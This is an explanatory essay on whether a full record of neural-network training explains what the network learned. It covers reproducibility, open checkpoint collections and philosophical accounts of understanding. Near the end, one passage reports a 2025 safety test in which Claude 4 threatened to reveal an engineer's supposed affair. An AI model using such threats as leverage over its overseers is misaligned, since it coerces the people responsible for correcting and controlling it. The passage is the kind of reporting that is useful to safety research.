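# Explaining what a neural network learned from the record of its training

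## What a complete record of training contains

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and training is the automatic procedure that sets those numbers from examples. Because training runs on computers, the people in charge of it can in principle record all of it: the starting numbers, every example in the order it was used, and every change that followed. Machine-learning researchers and philosophers of science disagree about how much such a record explains, partly because of what the record holds and partly because of which question someone wants it to answer.

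### Parameters, loss and updates

A function takes an input and returns an output. In a network that recognises animals, the input is a photograph's pixel values and the output is a score for each animal on a fixed list. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The network computes its output through a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are called parameters, or weights. Small language models for research have tens of millions of them, and large models have many billions. The architecture specifies the operations and their order. Changing the parameters while keeping the same architecture produces a different function.

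Training needs a measure of error. The loss is a single number, computed from the network's output and the correct answer, that grows as the two move apart. For each parameter one can then work out a slope: the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone grew by a tiny amount. The gradient, written ∇L, is the list of all these slopes. Moving every parameter a little way against its slope brings the loss down, as long as the step is small enough. One such move is an update, and the rule for it fits on a line:

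w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L

Here w(t) stands for the parameters after t updates, and η (eta) is the learning rate, a number the researchers choose to set how far each step goes. Stein and Raidl (2026) point out in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that this rule contains a loop. The slope for one parameter depends on the current values of the others, so every update changes the values from which the program computes the next one.

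The program usually averages the gradients over a batch of examples, then updates the parameters once. Each language model in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) received 143,000 updates, each from a batch of 1,024 text sequences, or about 2.1 million tokens. That comes to roughly 300 billion tokens per model. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. One version of the dataset held 207 billion tokens, so training on it lasted about one and a half epochs. The other held 334 billion, so training stopped before the end of the first epoch.

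A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the parameters at one moment, and the training trajectory is the sequence of parameter values from start to finish. The starting values and the order of the data are normally random. Computers make these "random" draws with a fixed calculation (the generator) that starts from a number (the seed), so anyone with the same generator and seed can repeat them. The architecture, loss function, learning rule, settings and data form the training recipe.

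### The same two examples in two orders

All of this can be worked through by hand in a small case. The model takes a number x and returns wx, where w is its only parameter. The loss is ½(wx − y)², where y is the correct answer for the example, and its slope with respect to w is (wx − y)x. The learning rate η is 0.5, and w starts at 0. The two training examples, written as (input, correct answer), are A = (1, 1) and B = (1, 0). They conflict because no single w gives 1 for A and 0 for B.

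If A comes first, the slope is (0 − 1) × 1 = −1, so w moves to 0 − 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. The slope for B is then (0.5 − 0) × 1 = 0.5, so w falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If training instead starts with B at w = 0, the model already gives the right answer, so the slope is zero and w does not change. Training on A then moves w to 0.5.

Training on A then B ends at w = 0.25, and training on B then A ends at w = 0.5. The two runs use the same data and every step of both is known, but the result still depends on the order. B's effect also depends on the order, since its update changes w by −0.25 in one run and leaves it unchanged in the other.

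More training does not remove the difference between the two runs. A second epoch in the same order brings them to 0.3125 and 0.625, and with further epochs they settle at one third and two thirds. The average loss over both examples is lowest at 0.5, which the run with B first happens to reach after one epoch before moving away. A smaller learning rate narrows the gap, and with η = 0.1 the runs settle near 0.47 and 0.53.

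Large networks show order effects too. Stein and Raidl cite a 2009 experiment by Bengio and colleagues, in which a network learned to sort shapes into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. How well it did on new shapes depended on whether training began with the easy ones (squares, circles, equilateral triangles) and on when the harder ones were introduced. But Biderman and colleagues found that a text's place in the training order did not affect the chance that a model would memorise it. A property of the whole model can stay the same even when a different order would have changed its individual parameters.

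### Replaying a run exactly

Stein and Raidl hold that a researcher with the learning algorithm, its settings, the training data and the source code has a complete representation of the learning dynamics. Nobody has one for the weather or an ecosystem, because nobody can measure a natural system with unlimited precision. They add that rounding errors and implementation details play some role. For someone who wants to rerun the training and get exactly the same parameters, most of the work is controlling those errors and details.

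The record must include the code, the starting parameters, and the order of the data, either stored or computed from the seed. It must also include the state of the optimizer, the part of the program that applies the updates. Many large runs, including Pythia's, use Adam, a refinement of the update rule in which each step also depends on running averages of earlier gradients. If a checkpoint holds the parameters without those averages, no one can continue the run exactly.

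A complete record also includes the hardware, which can affect the results of addition. Computers store most of these numbers in floating point, a format with a limited number of digits, and round after nearly every operation, so the order of addition can change the sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for training, splits a long sum over thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial sums in a pattern that varies with the hardware. Training consists largely of such sums, and each discrepancy affects the next gradient.

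A wrong last digit sometimes matters a great deal. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes how such errors accumulate over repeated steps and reports that deep learning is sometimes extremely sensitive to them. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on a trained model with 7 billion parameters, where changing the batch size, number of GPUs or GPU generation shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Those measurements concern the use of a model rather than its training, but the same arithmetic causes the errors in both.

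*Hawkeye* (2026) distinguishes numerical differences caused by programs that perform the same operations in different orders from those caused by chips whose designs produce different results for the same computation. The chips are harder to document because programmers can see only part of the numerical behaviour of Tensor Cores, the units in recent GPUs that multiply matrices. Even a complete copy of the source code therefore omits some of what determined the results of training.

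The most thorough attempt to close the gap comes from the company Gensyn. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine in the same software environment, and most machine-learning frameworks offer a mode for this. It is bitwise reproducible if it gives exactly the same bits on different kinds of hardware, which is much harder to achieve. Large developers also work on determinism. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior*, the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is deterministic from end to end.

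Donaghy and colleagues had to standardize more than the order of addition to get the same bits on every platform. Some chips compute a × b + c in one instruction and round once, while others round twice. Some treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero. Random-number generators also differ, so the same seed gives a different sequence on each of an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. The company's software makes all platforms follow the same conventions. In usual set-ups, the order of the batches changes with the number of GPUs, so the software also defines the training data as a single stream determined by the seed and the list of files.

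The resulting model, OPEN-1B, has 1.61 billion parameters and went through 80,957 updates on 48 GPUs. Gensyn published a checkpoint for every hundredth update and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) for each one, so that an outsider can replay a single step on a home computer and compare the results. Replaying the whole run on one machine is not feasible, so Gensyn proposes that many people check different steps. Making the run exactly repeatable made training about five times slower than with standard software, and the team could train on only a tenth as many tokens as were used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. OPEN-1B averages 50.1 on a set of ten tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B. These are the company's own figures.

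In practice, a record is a set of checkpoints plus the means to recompute what happened between them, because storing every value would take too much space. For OPEN-1B, at two bytes per parameter, a copy of the parameters after each update would take about 260 terabytes, and the optimizer's running averages would take another four times that. Unless the replay between checkpoints is exact, the recomputed stretches are close approximations to the original run.

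### Which records are public

Most developers release much less than this. The companies behind the best-known commercial models publish neither parameters nor data, and many developers of "open" models release the final parameters but little information about how they were trained. A few groups also publish the training history.

Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, has been the standard collection since 2023. It contains 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on public data in the same order. Each has 154 checkpoints: one at the start, ten during the first 512 updates, and one after every 1,000 updates from then on. A script can rebuild the exact batch used in any update. Anyone can obtain the data, code and checkpoints, so Biderman and colleagues call their work fully reproducible. A rerun would still give slightly different parameters, which is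 why Donaghy and colleagues say that Pythia, OLMo and similar families are not fully reproducible.

Pythia is now old. Its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and handles only 2,048 tokens of text at a time, according to *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit behind the OLMo models. Ai2 presents Olmicro as Pythia's successor. Olmicro includes five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them 1,000 updates apart, and the training data and code. Ai2 says researchers can trace how a capability develops, or branch off from a checkpoint and try a different training recipe.

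The main OLMo line has larger models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, with all intermediate checkpoints, the actual tokens of the training mixes, the code and the logs. The first and longest part of training, on general text, took about 44.5 days for the larger model (9.5 on 512 GPUs, then 35 on 1,024), including restarts after crashes. An exact record would have to cover those restarts too. In March, Ai2 (2026) added Olmo Hybrid, another fully open family with 7 billion parameters.

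Researchers use the old and new collections together. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) draws on OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia and two models from LLM360, another open project. It uses about twenty checkpoints for each model, so thousands of updates separate each checkpoint from the next.

### Four questions for the same record

Someone with a complete record of training that can be replayed exactly might want to learn four different things from it: what one update changed, why a parameter has its value, why the model acquired an ability, and how the finished model computes an output.

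The easiest question to answer is what one update changed. The record contains the parameters before and after the update, and running both versions of the model on the same input shows how its behaviour differs. In the hand calculation, B's update, made after A's, lowered both w and the model's output for x = 1 by 0.25.

A parameter's final value is its starting value plus all the changes made during training, in this case 0 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. This is true for a network of any size, but it is less clear whether the sum explains why the parameter has that value. B's share of the total depends on what came before it, and in a large network the sum has thousands of terms for each of billions of parameters. In 2023, Søgaard used the term training-opacity for this situation, in which experts cannot tell by inspection how the parameters resulted from the training data.

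An ability is a pattern in a model's behaviour over many inputs, and it usually involves many parameters at once. Tests on successive checkpoints can show when it appeared. To find out why, researchers generally need to know what would have happened under other conditions, and the record of a single run does not contain that. Biderman and colleagues went back and retrained their models with the last 7% or 21% of training altered, so that most pronouns in the text were feminine. A measure of gender bias fell. The original record made the comparison possible, but the evidence came from the new runs. (Retraining with new seeds is a comparison of the same kind.)

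Describing how the finished model computes an output requires only the final checkpoint, not the training history. For the one-parameter model, the description is "it multiplies the input by 0.25". For a large network, it is a list of all the multiplications and additions, which few people would accept as an account of how the network works. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) grant that researchers have a complete description of a trained network in this sense, but say that they still cannot tell how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog.

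The hand calculation also shows that different training histories can produce the same model. At w = 0, the slopes for A and B are −1 and 0. Training on both in one batch averages the slopes to −0.5, and a single update moves w to 0.25, the same value reached by training on A and then B. The two models compute every output in the same way, and nobody could tell from the final value of w which history produced it.

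## Understanding the training recipe and understanding the trained network

People who argue about AI in public tend to confuse how training produced a model with how the finished model works. Some say that nobody knows how these systems work, and others say that experts know all of the mathematics. Both are right, because engineers had to write down the mathematics before they could train anything, but they mostly cannot explain how the numbers that training produced lead to a particular answer.

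In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges distinguishes understanding how a network is trained from understanding the trained network. Anyone who remembers their calculus can follow gradient descent, and anyone can read the architecture and training objective in the code. But nobody can tell from the code what the model will write when asked for a poem about bees. Gyges accepts the common dismissal that a language model is just statistics about words, but we learn very little about a particular model from that description, just as we learn very little about a particular river from knowing that it is water.

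The phrase "black box" obscures the same distinction. At a university event in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany showed a slide saying that modern AIs are black boxes and that no expert fully understands them. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) describes sitting in the audience, waiting to give a talk claiming that AI is not a black box. He agrees that nobody fully understands the models, but objects that the slide mixed this with a second claim, that nobody can look inside them, which is true only for customers who send text to a company's server and get text back. Someone who has the parameters can read the network's internal state layer by layer. Henry compares this to the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does. He uses the comparison to ask for patience with a young field,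 but it is also an example of a complete diagram that hasn't settled the matter in about forty years.

### The claim that the problem was solved

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent an open letter to President Biden, and it later submitted evidence to the UK Parliament. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) quotes the firm as writing that advocates of safety rules often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm did not name the advancements. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, told a US Senate forum on 6 December that the industry had "now solved this problem" (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023).

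Casado relied on the claim to defend open-source AI. He argued that openness makes software safer because thousands of people can go through every line and find the flaws. That works for ordinary code because reviewers can read it. A published model is mostly a file of parameters, which reviewers cannot read in the same way, so the comparison with code fails unless someone has made the parameters readable. His defense therefore depended on the trained network being as open to inspection as the training recipe.

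Few people defended the claim for long. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of models, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. The statement's signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of Meta's AI research, the economist Tyler Cowen and the programmer John Carmack. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carmack later said that he had not proofread it and that the passage was "clearly incorrect", though he did not care much about the issue. Casado also conceded the point when pressed. *Lies and deception* (2024), an article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, notes that months later Casado still had the letter pinned to the top of his Twitter page. Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

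The heads of the AI companies have said the opposite of what the firm told Biden. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a summit in Geneva in 2024 that "we certainly have not solved interpretability", meaning the effort to work out what goes on inside a model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that outsiders are right to be alarmed when they learn that developers do not understand their own creations, and called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Axios' column *Behind the Curtain* quoted both men in June 2025 and reported that no AI company disputed the point. The companies maintained that people can control and trust a technology without fully understanding it. In September 2026, the column was still reporting that leading developers admit they do not fully understand their systems (VandeHei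 and Allen, 2026).

"Unprecedented" probably goes too far. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) gives the example of the steam engine, which people ran for a long time knowing only that it worked, until trying to find out why led to thermodynamics. Gyges makes a similar point about medicines, since nobody knows exactly how some of them act at the molecular level. The company heads and the critics of their companies agree on the narrower point that nobody can explain most of what a trained network does.

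### Weather, rocket exhaust and training data

People disagree more about how much that matters. Ruthenis (2023) argued that it is cause for alarm in *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, a December post on the forum LessWrong. He granted that specialists understand architectures and training dynamics, but said they do not know the algorithms that a model carries out in a forward pass, the computation that takes one input to one output. From conversations and online comments, not survey data, he suspected that the public does not know this and imagines that a programmer wrote and understood each thing ChatGPT can do. He expected that people would be much more concerned about AI if they knew, and he thought that campaigners for regulation could build on that concern.

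A user called 1a3orn replied that this is a very high standard for understanding. On 1a3orn's reading, understanding a forward pass means replacing a dense web of causes with a simple diagram of a few readably labeled parts, so that a person can reason about what will happen without consulting the full web. By that standard, people also don't understand the weather, the flow inside rocket exhaust, the immune system or one another's brains, yet they still board planes.

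In the second half of the reply, which is about control, 1a3orn argues that nobody can edit a finished language model predictably without further training, but people who are still training one can steer it quite predictably through the data. Similarly, engineers cannot reshape the exhaust once it has left the rocket, but they can change the rocket. 1a3orn makes four predictions. Every language model that plays chess well will turn out to have had plenty of chess in its training data. The first models that are good agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) will have had a lot of agent-like data, and will do best where that data was best. Developers will be able to choose data that produces an effective agent that does badly on a test of textbook knowledge. Even if tools for reading networks become twenty times better, people will still use training to give models new behaviour.

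Some of the examples help 1a3orn more than others. Meteorologists cannot follow every parcel of air, but they can reason in terms of fronts, pressure systems and jet streams before they run a forecast. Rocket engineers can do the same with thrust, temperature and pressure. Both therefore have a version of the simple diagram, and nobody has anything comparable for a whole language model. Brains and immune systems are closer to language models in this respect, but another commenter pointed out that people know from experience that other humans mostly want fairly normal things and do not have superhuman abilities.

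Ruthenis did not dispute the facts. He answered that people feel safe with a technology for several reasons, and that one reason they feel safe with AI is that they believe it is "just software". Telling them it is as chaotic as the weather would hardly reassure them. A third participant concluded that the two disagreed more about messaging than about facts, which seems right.

The one substantive disagreement in the thread was about what safety researchers should study. 1a3orn thinks they should study how models generalise from their training data, and estimated that ten times as many were studying the insides of models. One commenter replied that a model can be accurate beyond its data only if it has built an accurate picture of the world, and that it is hard to see how anyone could study that picture without looking inside the model. Another compared the problem to learning how a car performs,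 where one should drive the car and take measurements but also open the bonnet. 1a3orn's first three predictions concern abilities that resemble the training data, so they help less with situations the data did not cover.

### Lillicrap and Kording's argument

1a3orn's simple diagram is close to what Lillicrap and Kording had in mind four years earlier, when they argued that people understand networks better through their training than through their finished parameters. They reason that a person needs a compact description of a system to understand it meaningfully. The code that builds and trains a network is compact, under 100 lines for one that learns to recognise objects, but what the network learns from a complicated world is not. They conclude that, for the moment, architecture, loss function and learning rule are the best way to understand a network. Brains also learn from a complicated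 world, so Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

Lillicrap and Kording limit their claim with "for the moment", and they do not claim to have proved that trained networks are beyond understanding. For them, success would be an intermediate language, between the parameters and plain English, in which a programmer could write a powerful network directly and skip the training. The forum post *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* proposes a similar test, in which researchers would write by hand small programs that do part of what trained systems do and that nobody knew how to write before. The field has advanced in nearly the opposite way. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the last decade's progress did not come from someone carefully designing a good network.

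Lillicrap and Kording use two games to illustrate what they mean by compact. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules, ranked by importance, can never lose. Nobody has found such rules for Go. Counting only reasonably likely games, with 800 moves and 100 options for each, there are 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰. Knowledge that rules out half of them is no real help, because 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹ remain. Any small set of rules for Go also leaves out a great deal that would improve play. People have long written instruction books on the game, but Lillicrap and Kording judge the attempt to distil it largely a failure.

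The stronger half of this argument is that people searched hard for a small set of rules for playing Go well, and each set they found left so much out. The size of the game is weaker evidence, because a huge number of possibilities can have a short description. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With large enough heaps, there are more possible games of Nim than of Go, yet one short rule about the binary digits of the heap sizes gives perfect play.

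Some neuroscientists expect to find a middle-level description of the brain like the one physics has for a gas. No one could list the position and speed of every molecule in a litre of gas, but temperature, pressure and a few other quantities are enough to predict how it will behave. Lillicrap and Kording reply that a gas is a special case because its particles are interchangeable and each soon loses the traces of its past. A brain cell may be unlike every other and carry effects that go back to the animal's birth.

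Their reasons apply to artificial networks as well. Swapping the two parameters of a model that computes 3a + b makes it compute a + 3b instead. Swapping whole neurons, the small units that combine several inputs into one number, only relabels the network if they keep all their connections. Each parameter's value also includes the sum of every change made to it since training began. This weakens the steam-engine precedent too, because the theory that eventually explained steam engines describes matter whose particles are interchangeable. Some average properties of a network may still follow simple laws, but Lillicrap and Kording deny that a compact middle-level description could itself perform the brain's or the network's tasks in a complicated world.

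### Whether understanding has to be compact

In their reply, *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) argue that understanding does not require a compact description. In their example, a model has 1,000 parameters and its code runs to 10,000 lines. The code is longer, but people still understand it better. The two authors use compactness only to choose between descriptions that are otherwise equally good.

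Ierusalem and Senin replace it with three requirements. A description has to cover the system at every level of abstraction, leave no surprises between levels, so that the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts, and remain valid as new facts emerge. Ordinary code does well on all three. A programmer who finds a mistake in it can explain why it is a mistake and what it will affect, while an engineer who makes a bad choice in a network's architecture often cannot. This is a strict general definition that few sciences would fully meet, but Ierusalem and Senin treat each requirement as a matter of degree.

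Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, supports them. Chess has no three-rule solution, and Deep Blue was a large program, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that its engineers could have told you exactly what each number in it meant and predicted with some confidence how changing one would change the program's behaviour. They could not have told you its next move without running it. Otherwise, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. They understood the program's parts and how these fitted together, but had no short summary of the play that resulted.

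Lillicrap and Kording value compactness because someone who grasps the idea behind a network can produce variants and use them on other problems. A long program allows the same if a person can work on one part without keeping the rest in mind. This also suggests that people need parts they can take one at a time, and that a short description is only the easiest way to get them. Lillicrap and Kording do allow that someone may yet find a way to reason about systems that have no compact description. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because nobody can yet divide most of a large network into such parts either.

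### The data in the recipe

The second premise holds only if the recipe leaves out the data. Lillicrap and Kording write that a few equations can specify the architecture, loss function, learning rule and optimisation method, but that nobody can communicate the data in any straightforward way. Someone could read every image label aloud to another person, and the listener would still not grasp the whole. A language model's training data is too long for anyone even to read aloud. Each Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which would take about 1,700 years to read without a break at 250 words a minute, assuming three words for every four tokens.

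The omission matters because the same code yields different models from different data. The one-parameter model from the hand calculation ends up close to w = 1 if it trains on example A alone and stays at w = 0 if it trains on B alone. The update rule is the same in both cases, so someone who knew only the rule could not predict which result to expect. The compact part of the recipe explains how networks of a certain type learn, but explaining what a particular network learned requires looking at the data.

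Developers can still know something about the data without having read all of it, and 1a3orn's reply is strongest here. They know roughly how much code, chess or French went in, and they can change the mixture. EleutherAI's researchers lowered Pythia's measured gender bias by changing pronouns in the data, without having to read all 300 billion tokens first. This rough knowledge helps developers predict what kind of ability a kind of text will produce, but it is much less help in explaining why the model gets one chess position right and blunders in the next.

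Ierusalem and Senin think that even the compact training recipe is less well understood than it looks. They write that understanding a network's code is no more an understanding of the network than a description of the brain in terms of physics is an understanding of the brain. In practice, engineers try out settings and rules of thumb until something works. Their abstract proposes a test for real understanding, in which an expert who is told that the best possible model for a task has 100 layers could answer that it has 101. No one could do that in 2019. Lillicrap and Kording similarly report that engineers mostly inspect a network's internal values to see whether learning has stalled, which helps them fix the training but doesn't show what the network computes. Lillicrap and Kording's conclusion still holds, because they say only that the recipe is the best route available, and a poor understanding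 of the recipe can still be better than almost no understanding of the trained network.

### Whether anyone can summarise what a network learned

Lillicrap and Kording support the third premise with the example of what adults know about balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. None of these facts follows from anything else, so no formula can replace the list. By one estimate, people recognise around 30,000 categories of objects, and they know something about each. By another, a person's knowledge of their own language takes up more than a megabyte. Networks also seem hard to compress. Researchers can shrink an image classifier by training a smaller network to imitate it (distillation), but at the time nobody could readily get below about 100,000 parameters for ImageNet, a standard collection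 of photographs. The smaller networks were no easier for people to understand.

Gyges considers the extreme case in which training produces a system with no redundancy. No explanation of that system could be shorter than the system itself, so if it had billions of parameters, no person could take the explanation in. Distillation shows that real networks have some redundancy, since it would not work otherwise, but how much they have is an open question.

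A bigger gap in the premise is that a network may be impossible to compress and still be easy to explain. An encyclopedia is full of facts that nobody could derive from one another, but its organization is simple, with entries in alphabetical order that refer to each other by title. A network could likewise hold many incompressible facts and use a fairly simple procedure to find and combine them. Lillicrap and Kording show that no short description could replace the network and still do its job, but an explanation only has to describe how the network does that job. Researchers who found [circuits] inside trained networks were looking for explanations of this sort.

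Yudkowsky and Soares describe an example from 2024, when language models often claimed that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce looked at which internal values were unusually high when Llama 3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, made this mistake. Some of those values were usually associated with dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses, and in dates and verses 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed these values, the model answered correctly. This gave them a short, tested explanation of one error in a very large system. Yudkowsky and Soares were impressed, but remarked that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

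Experts disagree about how far such work can go. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in October 2024 that for fundamental reasons he did not expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, beyond some interesting clues. He hoped for systems that reach their answers through steps people can interpret. Two years later, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued nearly the reverse. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that a project he had started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 2% of neurons readable, but that his preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B now suggests close to 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. Nanda objected that Cammarata defines a single job too loosely and that several of the examples still seem to mix meanings.

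If Cammarata is right, the result would be a label for nearly every neuron in a model that has a great many of them, which is far less compact than three rules for tic-tac-toe. That would still not be understanding by Lillicrap and Kording's standard, and by Ierusalem and Senin's it would be a description at one level that still had to be connected to the model's behaviour.

### What philosophers of science count as understanding

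Much of this depends on what "understanding" means, which philosophers of science have tried to define. Henk de Regt, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that fits the evidence, does not contradict itself and is intelligible to them. Intelligibility depends on the scientists' skills as well as on the theory. One sign of it is that they can see the theory's characteristic consequences in qualitative terms, without exact calculation. For example, a physicist who knows the theory of gases can see that heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often.

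De Regt treats compactness as one of several qualities that can make a theory easier to use, not as a requirement, which puts him nearer to Ierusalem and Senin on that point. On the main question, the recipe does better on de Regt's test. Nobody can look at a billion parameters and say even roughly what the model will do, whereas an experienced engineer can foresee that too high a learning rate will make the loss jump around, or that a model with no chess in its data will play badly. But de Regt also asks for an explanation of the phenomenon, so the verdict depends on which phenomenon is being explained. The same engineer might understand why a model can play chess without knowing why it gave away its queen in a particular game.

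Johannes Lenhard's account of understanding is less demanding. *Surprised by a Nanowire* (2006) discusses a computer simulation in which physicists pulled a nickel tip away from a gold surface and saw a thin wire of gold atoms form between the two. They had programmed in the forces between the atoms but had not expected the wire, because too many interactions lay between those forces and the result. Lenhard argues that researchers who vary such a simulation and watch what happens can gain pragmatic understanding, meaning that they can learn to anticipate and control its behaviour even if they never see how the result follows from the equations.

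His account fits 1a3orn's argument very well. People who train models also know the basic rules, cannot trace them through to the outcome, and learn by trying variations. A commenter on *AI as a science* made a similar point about the Wright brothers, who found the published aerodynamic figures unreliable, compiled their own from experiments, and got their glider to fly. Pragmatic understanding may start with the kind of work that Ierusalem and Senin dismiss as a search for rules of thumb.

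Understanding the training recipe explains a trained network only to the extent that people can anticipate and control what the network does. In a 2025 safety test, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude 4, access to fictional emails, and the model threatened to reveal an engineer's supposed affair. Anthropic had chosen the training recipe and had all the model's parameters, but according to Axios, it could not fully explain why the model made the threat.

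## Why experts cannot say how training produced the parameters

Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes training-opacity from inference-opacity. A network is training-opaque if experts inspecting it cannot say how the data led to its parameters, and inference-opaque if they cannot say why in general it gives an output y for an input x.

He compares this with two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis. The doctor could cite evidence from the case itself, such as a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or cite the cases they learned from, such as past patients with identical symptoms who had cancer.

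We can lack either kind of explanation without lacking the other. In principle, a network's random starting parameters could exactly match those that another run reached after a million examples, though the chance is tiny. The two networks would be equally hard to interpret, so Søgaard concludes that a model's history does not affect its inference-opacity.

Other philosophers had drawn related distinctions. Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque when a scientist cannot possibly know everything relevant to justifying claims based on it. Kathleen Creel separated knowledge of an algorithm from knowledge of the code that implements it and of how that code ran on particular hardware. Both of Søgaard's definitions concern the algorithm, so he leaves rounding errors and chip designs aside. Florian Boge's distinction is the closest to Søgaard's.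 Boge's how-opacity concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, and his what-opacity concerns what it has learned. Boge thinks that only deep networks are what-opaque, but people commonly attribute inference-opacity to older methods too, so what-opacity and inference-opacity cannot be quite the same.

### Adding one property to a transparent model

Søgaard wants to know which properties are enough, on their own, to make a model opaque. He starts with a model that people already find transparent, adds one property and asks whether the result is opaque. One of his reviewers recognised this as Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in a single respect. Removing a property from a network to see if it becomes clear is a poor test, because opacity may have several sources. Similarly, a book may be hard to read because of both its topic and its long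 sentences, and shortening the sentences would still leave readers struggling with the topic.

A person can build a small decision tree or a small Naive Bayes classifier by hand, and the order of the training examples doesn't affect the result. A decision tree is a set of nested questions, such as whether an object is red and, if so, whether it is a cylinder. A Naive Bayes classifier combines probabilities estimated separately for each feature. To sort film reviews, for example, a program counts how often each word occurs in positive and negative reviews, then combines those frequencies for the words in a new review.

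Size alone can make a model inference-opaque. Someone can explain a Naive Bayes model's verdict on a short review by saying that four positive words outweighed two negative ones. As reviews get longer, the list of words becomes too long to remember, and for some problems no short list is enough to explain the verdict. But even a huge Naive Bayes model is not training-opaque, because each of its numbers is a simple frequency in the data. Anyone can see where a given number came from, even if the model has a billion of them.

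Continuity, meaning the use of smoothly varying quantities instead of yes-or-no values, is not enough to cause either kind of opacity, since Naive Bayes already works with probabilities. Nonlinearity is not enough either. Many networks use functions whose slope changes at a threshold, much as a tax rate changes above a certain income. Søgaard chains two such functions together. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3 if that result is above 15, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. One can work out by hand that the chain returns x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. Longer chains are harder to follow, but Søgaard attributes that to their size.

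He uses "instrumentality" for a network's reliance on internal quantities that nobody gave a meaning. Scientists also invent intermediate quantities. For example, momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is itself volume times density. A small model with a few such quantities is still easy to understand, so instrumentality fails the test as well.

That leaves incrementality, which means updating the parameters from one small batch after another. Søgaard finds that this is enough to make a model training-opaque unless the order of the examples is guaranteed not to affect the result. The ID5R algorithm, for instance, builds a decision tree one example at a time but arrives at the same tree whatever the order, so it is not training-opaque. A perceptron (a network with a single layer) has no such guarantee. On his account, even a network with two parameters is training-opaque, because thousands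 or millions of examples affect each parameter in a random order that nobody records.

He adds the bold hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque, though he admits he has no proof that size is the only source of this opacity. He also considers the objection that the five properties may together cause opacity that none causes alone, which testing them one at a time cannot detect. He replies that many networks lack one of the five, and that small versions of some other algorithms are easy to read despite being both instrumental and incremental. This helps answer the objection for inference-opacity, but it does not rule out that training becomes opaque only when incrementality combines with something else.

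### When someone keeps the order

The two-parameter case depends on the order of the training data being lost, but developers can keep that order, as EleutherAI did for Pythia, or recompute it from the seed. Søgaard partly accepts this. He writes that what led a network to its function is inaccessible without the training history, "but not in its presence".

He uses this point to argue that networks are in practice less opaque than people. He gives the example of a doctor, Mary, whose previous patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses it in a new patient with bushy eyebrows, nobody can find out whether the eyebrows influenced her, and she may have forgotten the earlier faces. A researcher who had a network's training history could at least look up the earlier cases.

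If the lost order were the whole problem, publishing it would make training transparent. In very simple models it does. When the input is always 1, the one-parameter model from the hand calculation follows this rule:

new w = (1 − η) × old w + η × correct answer

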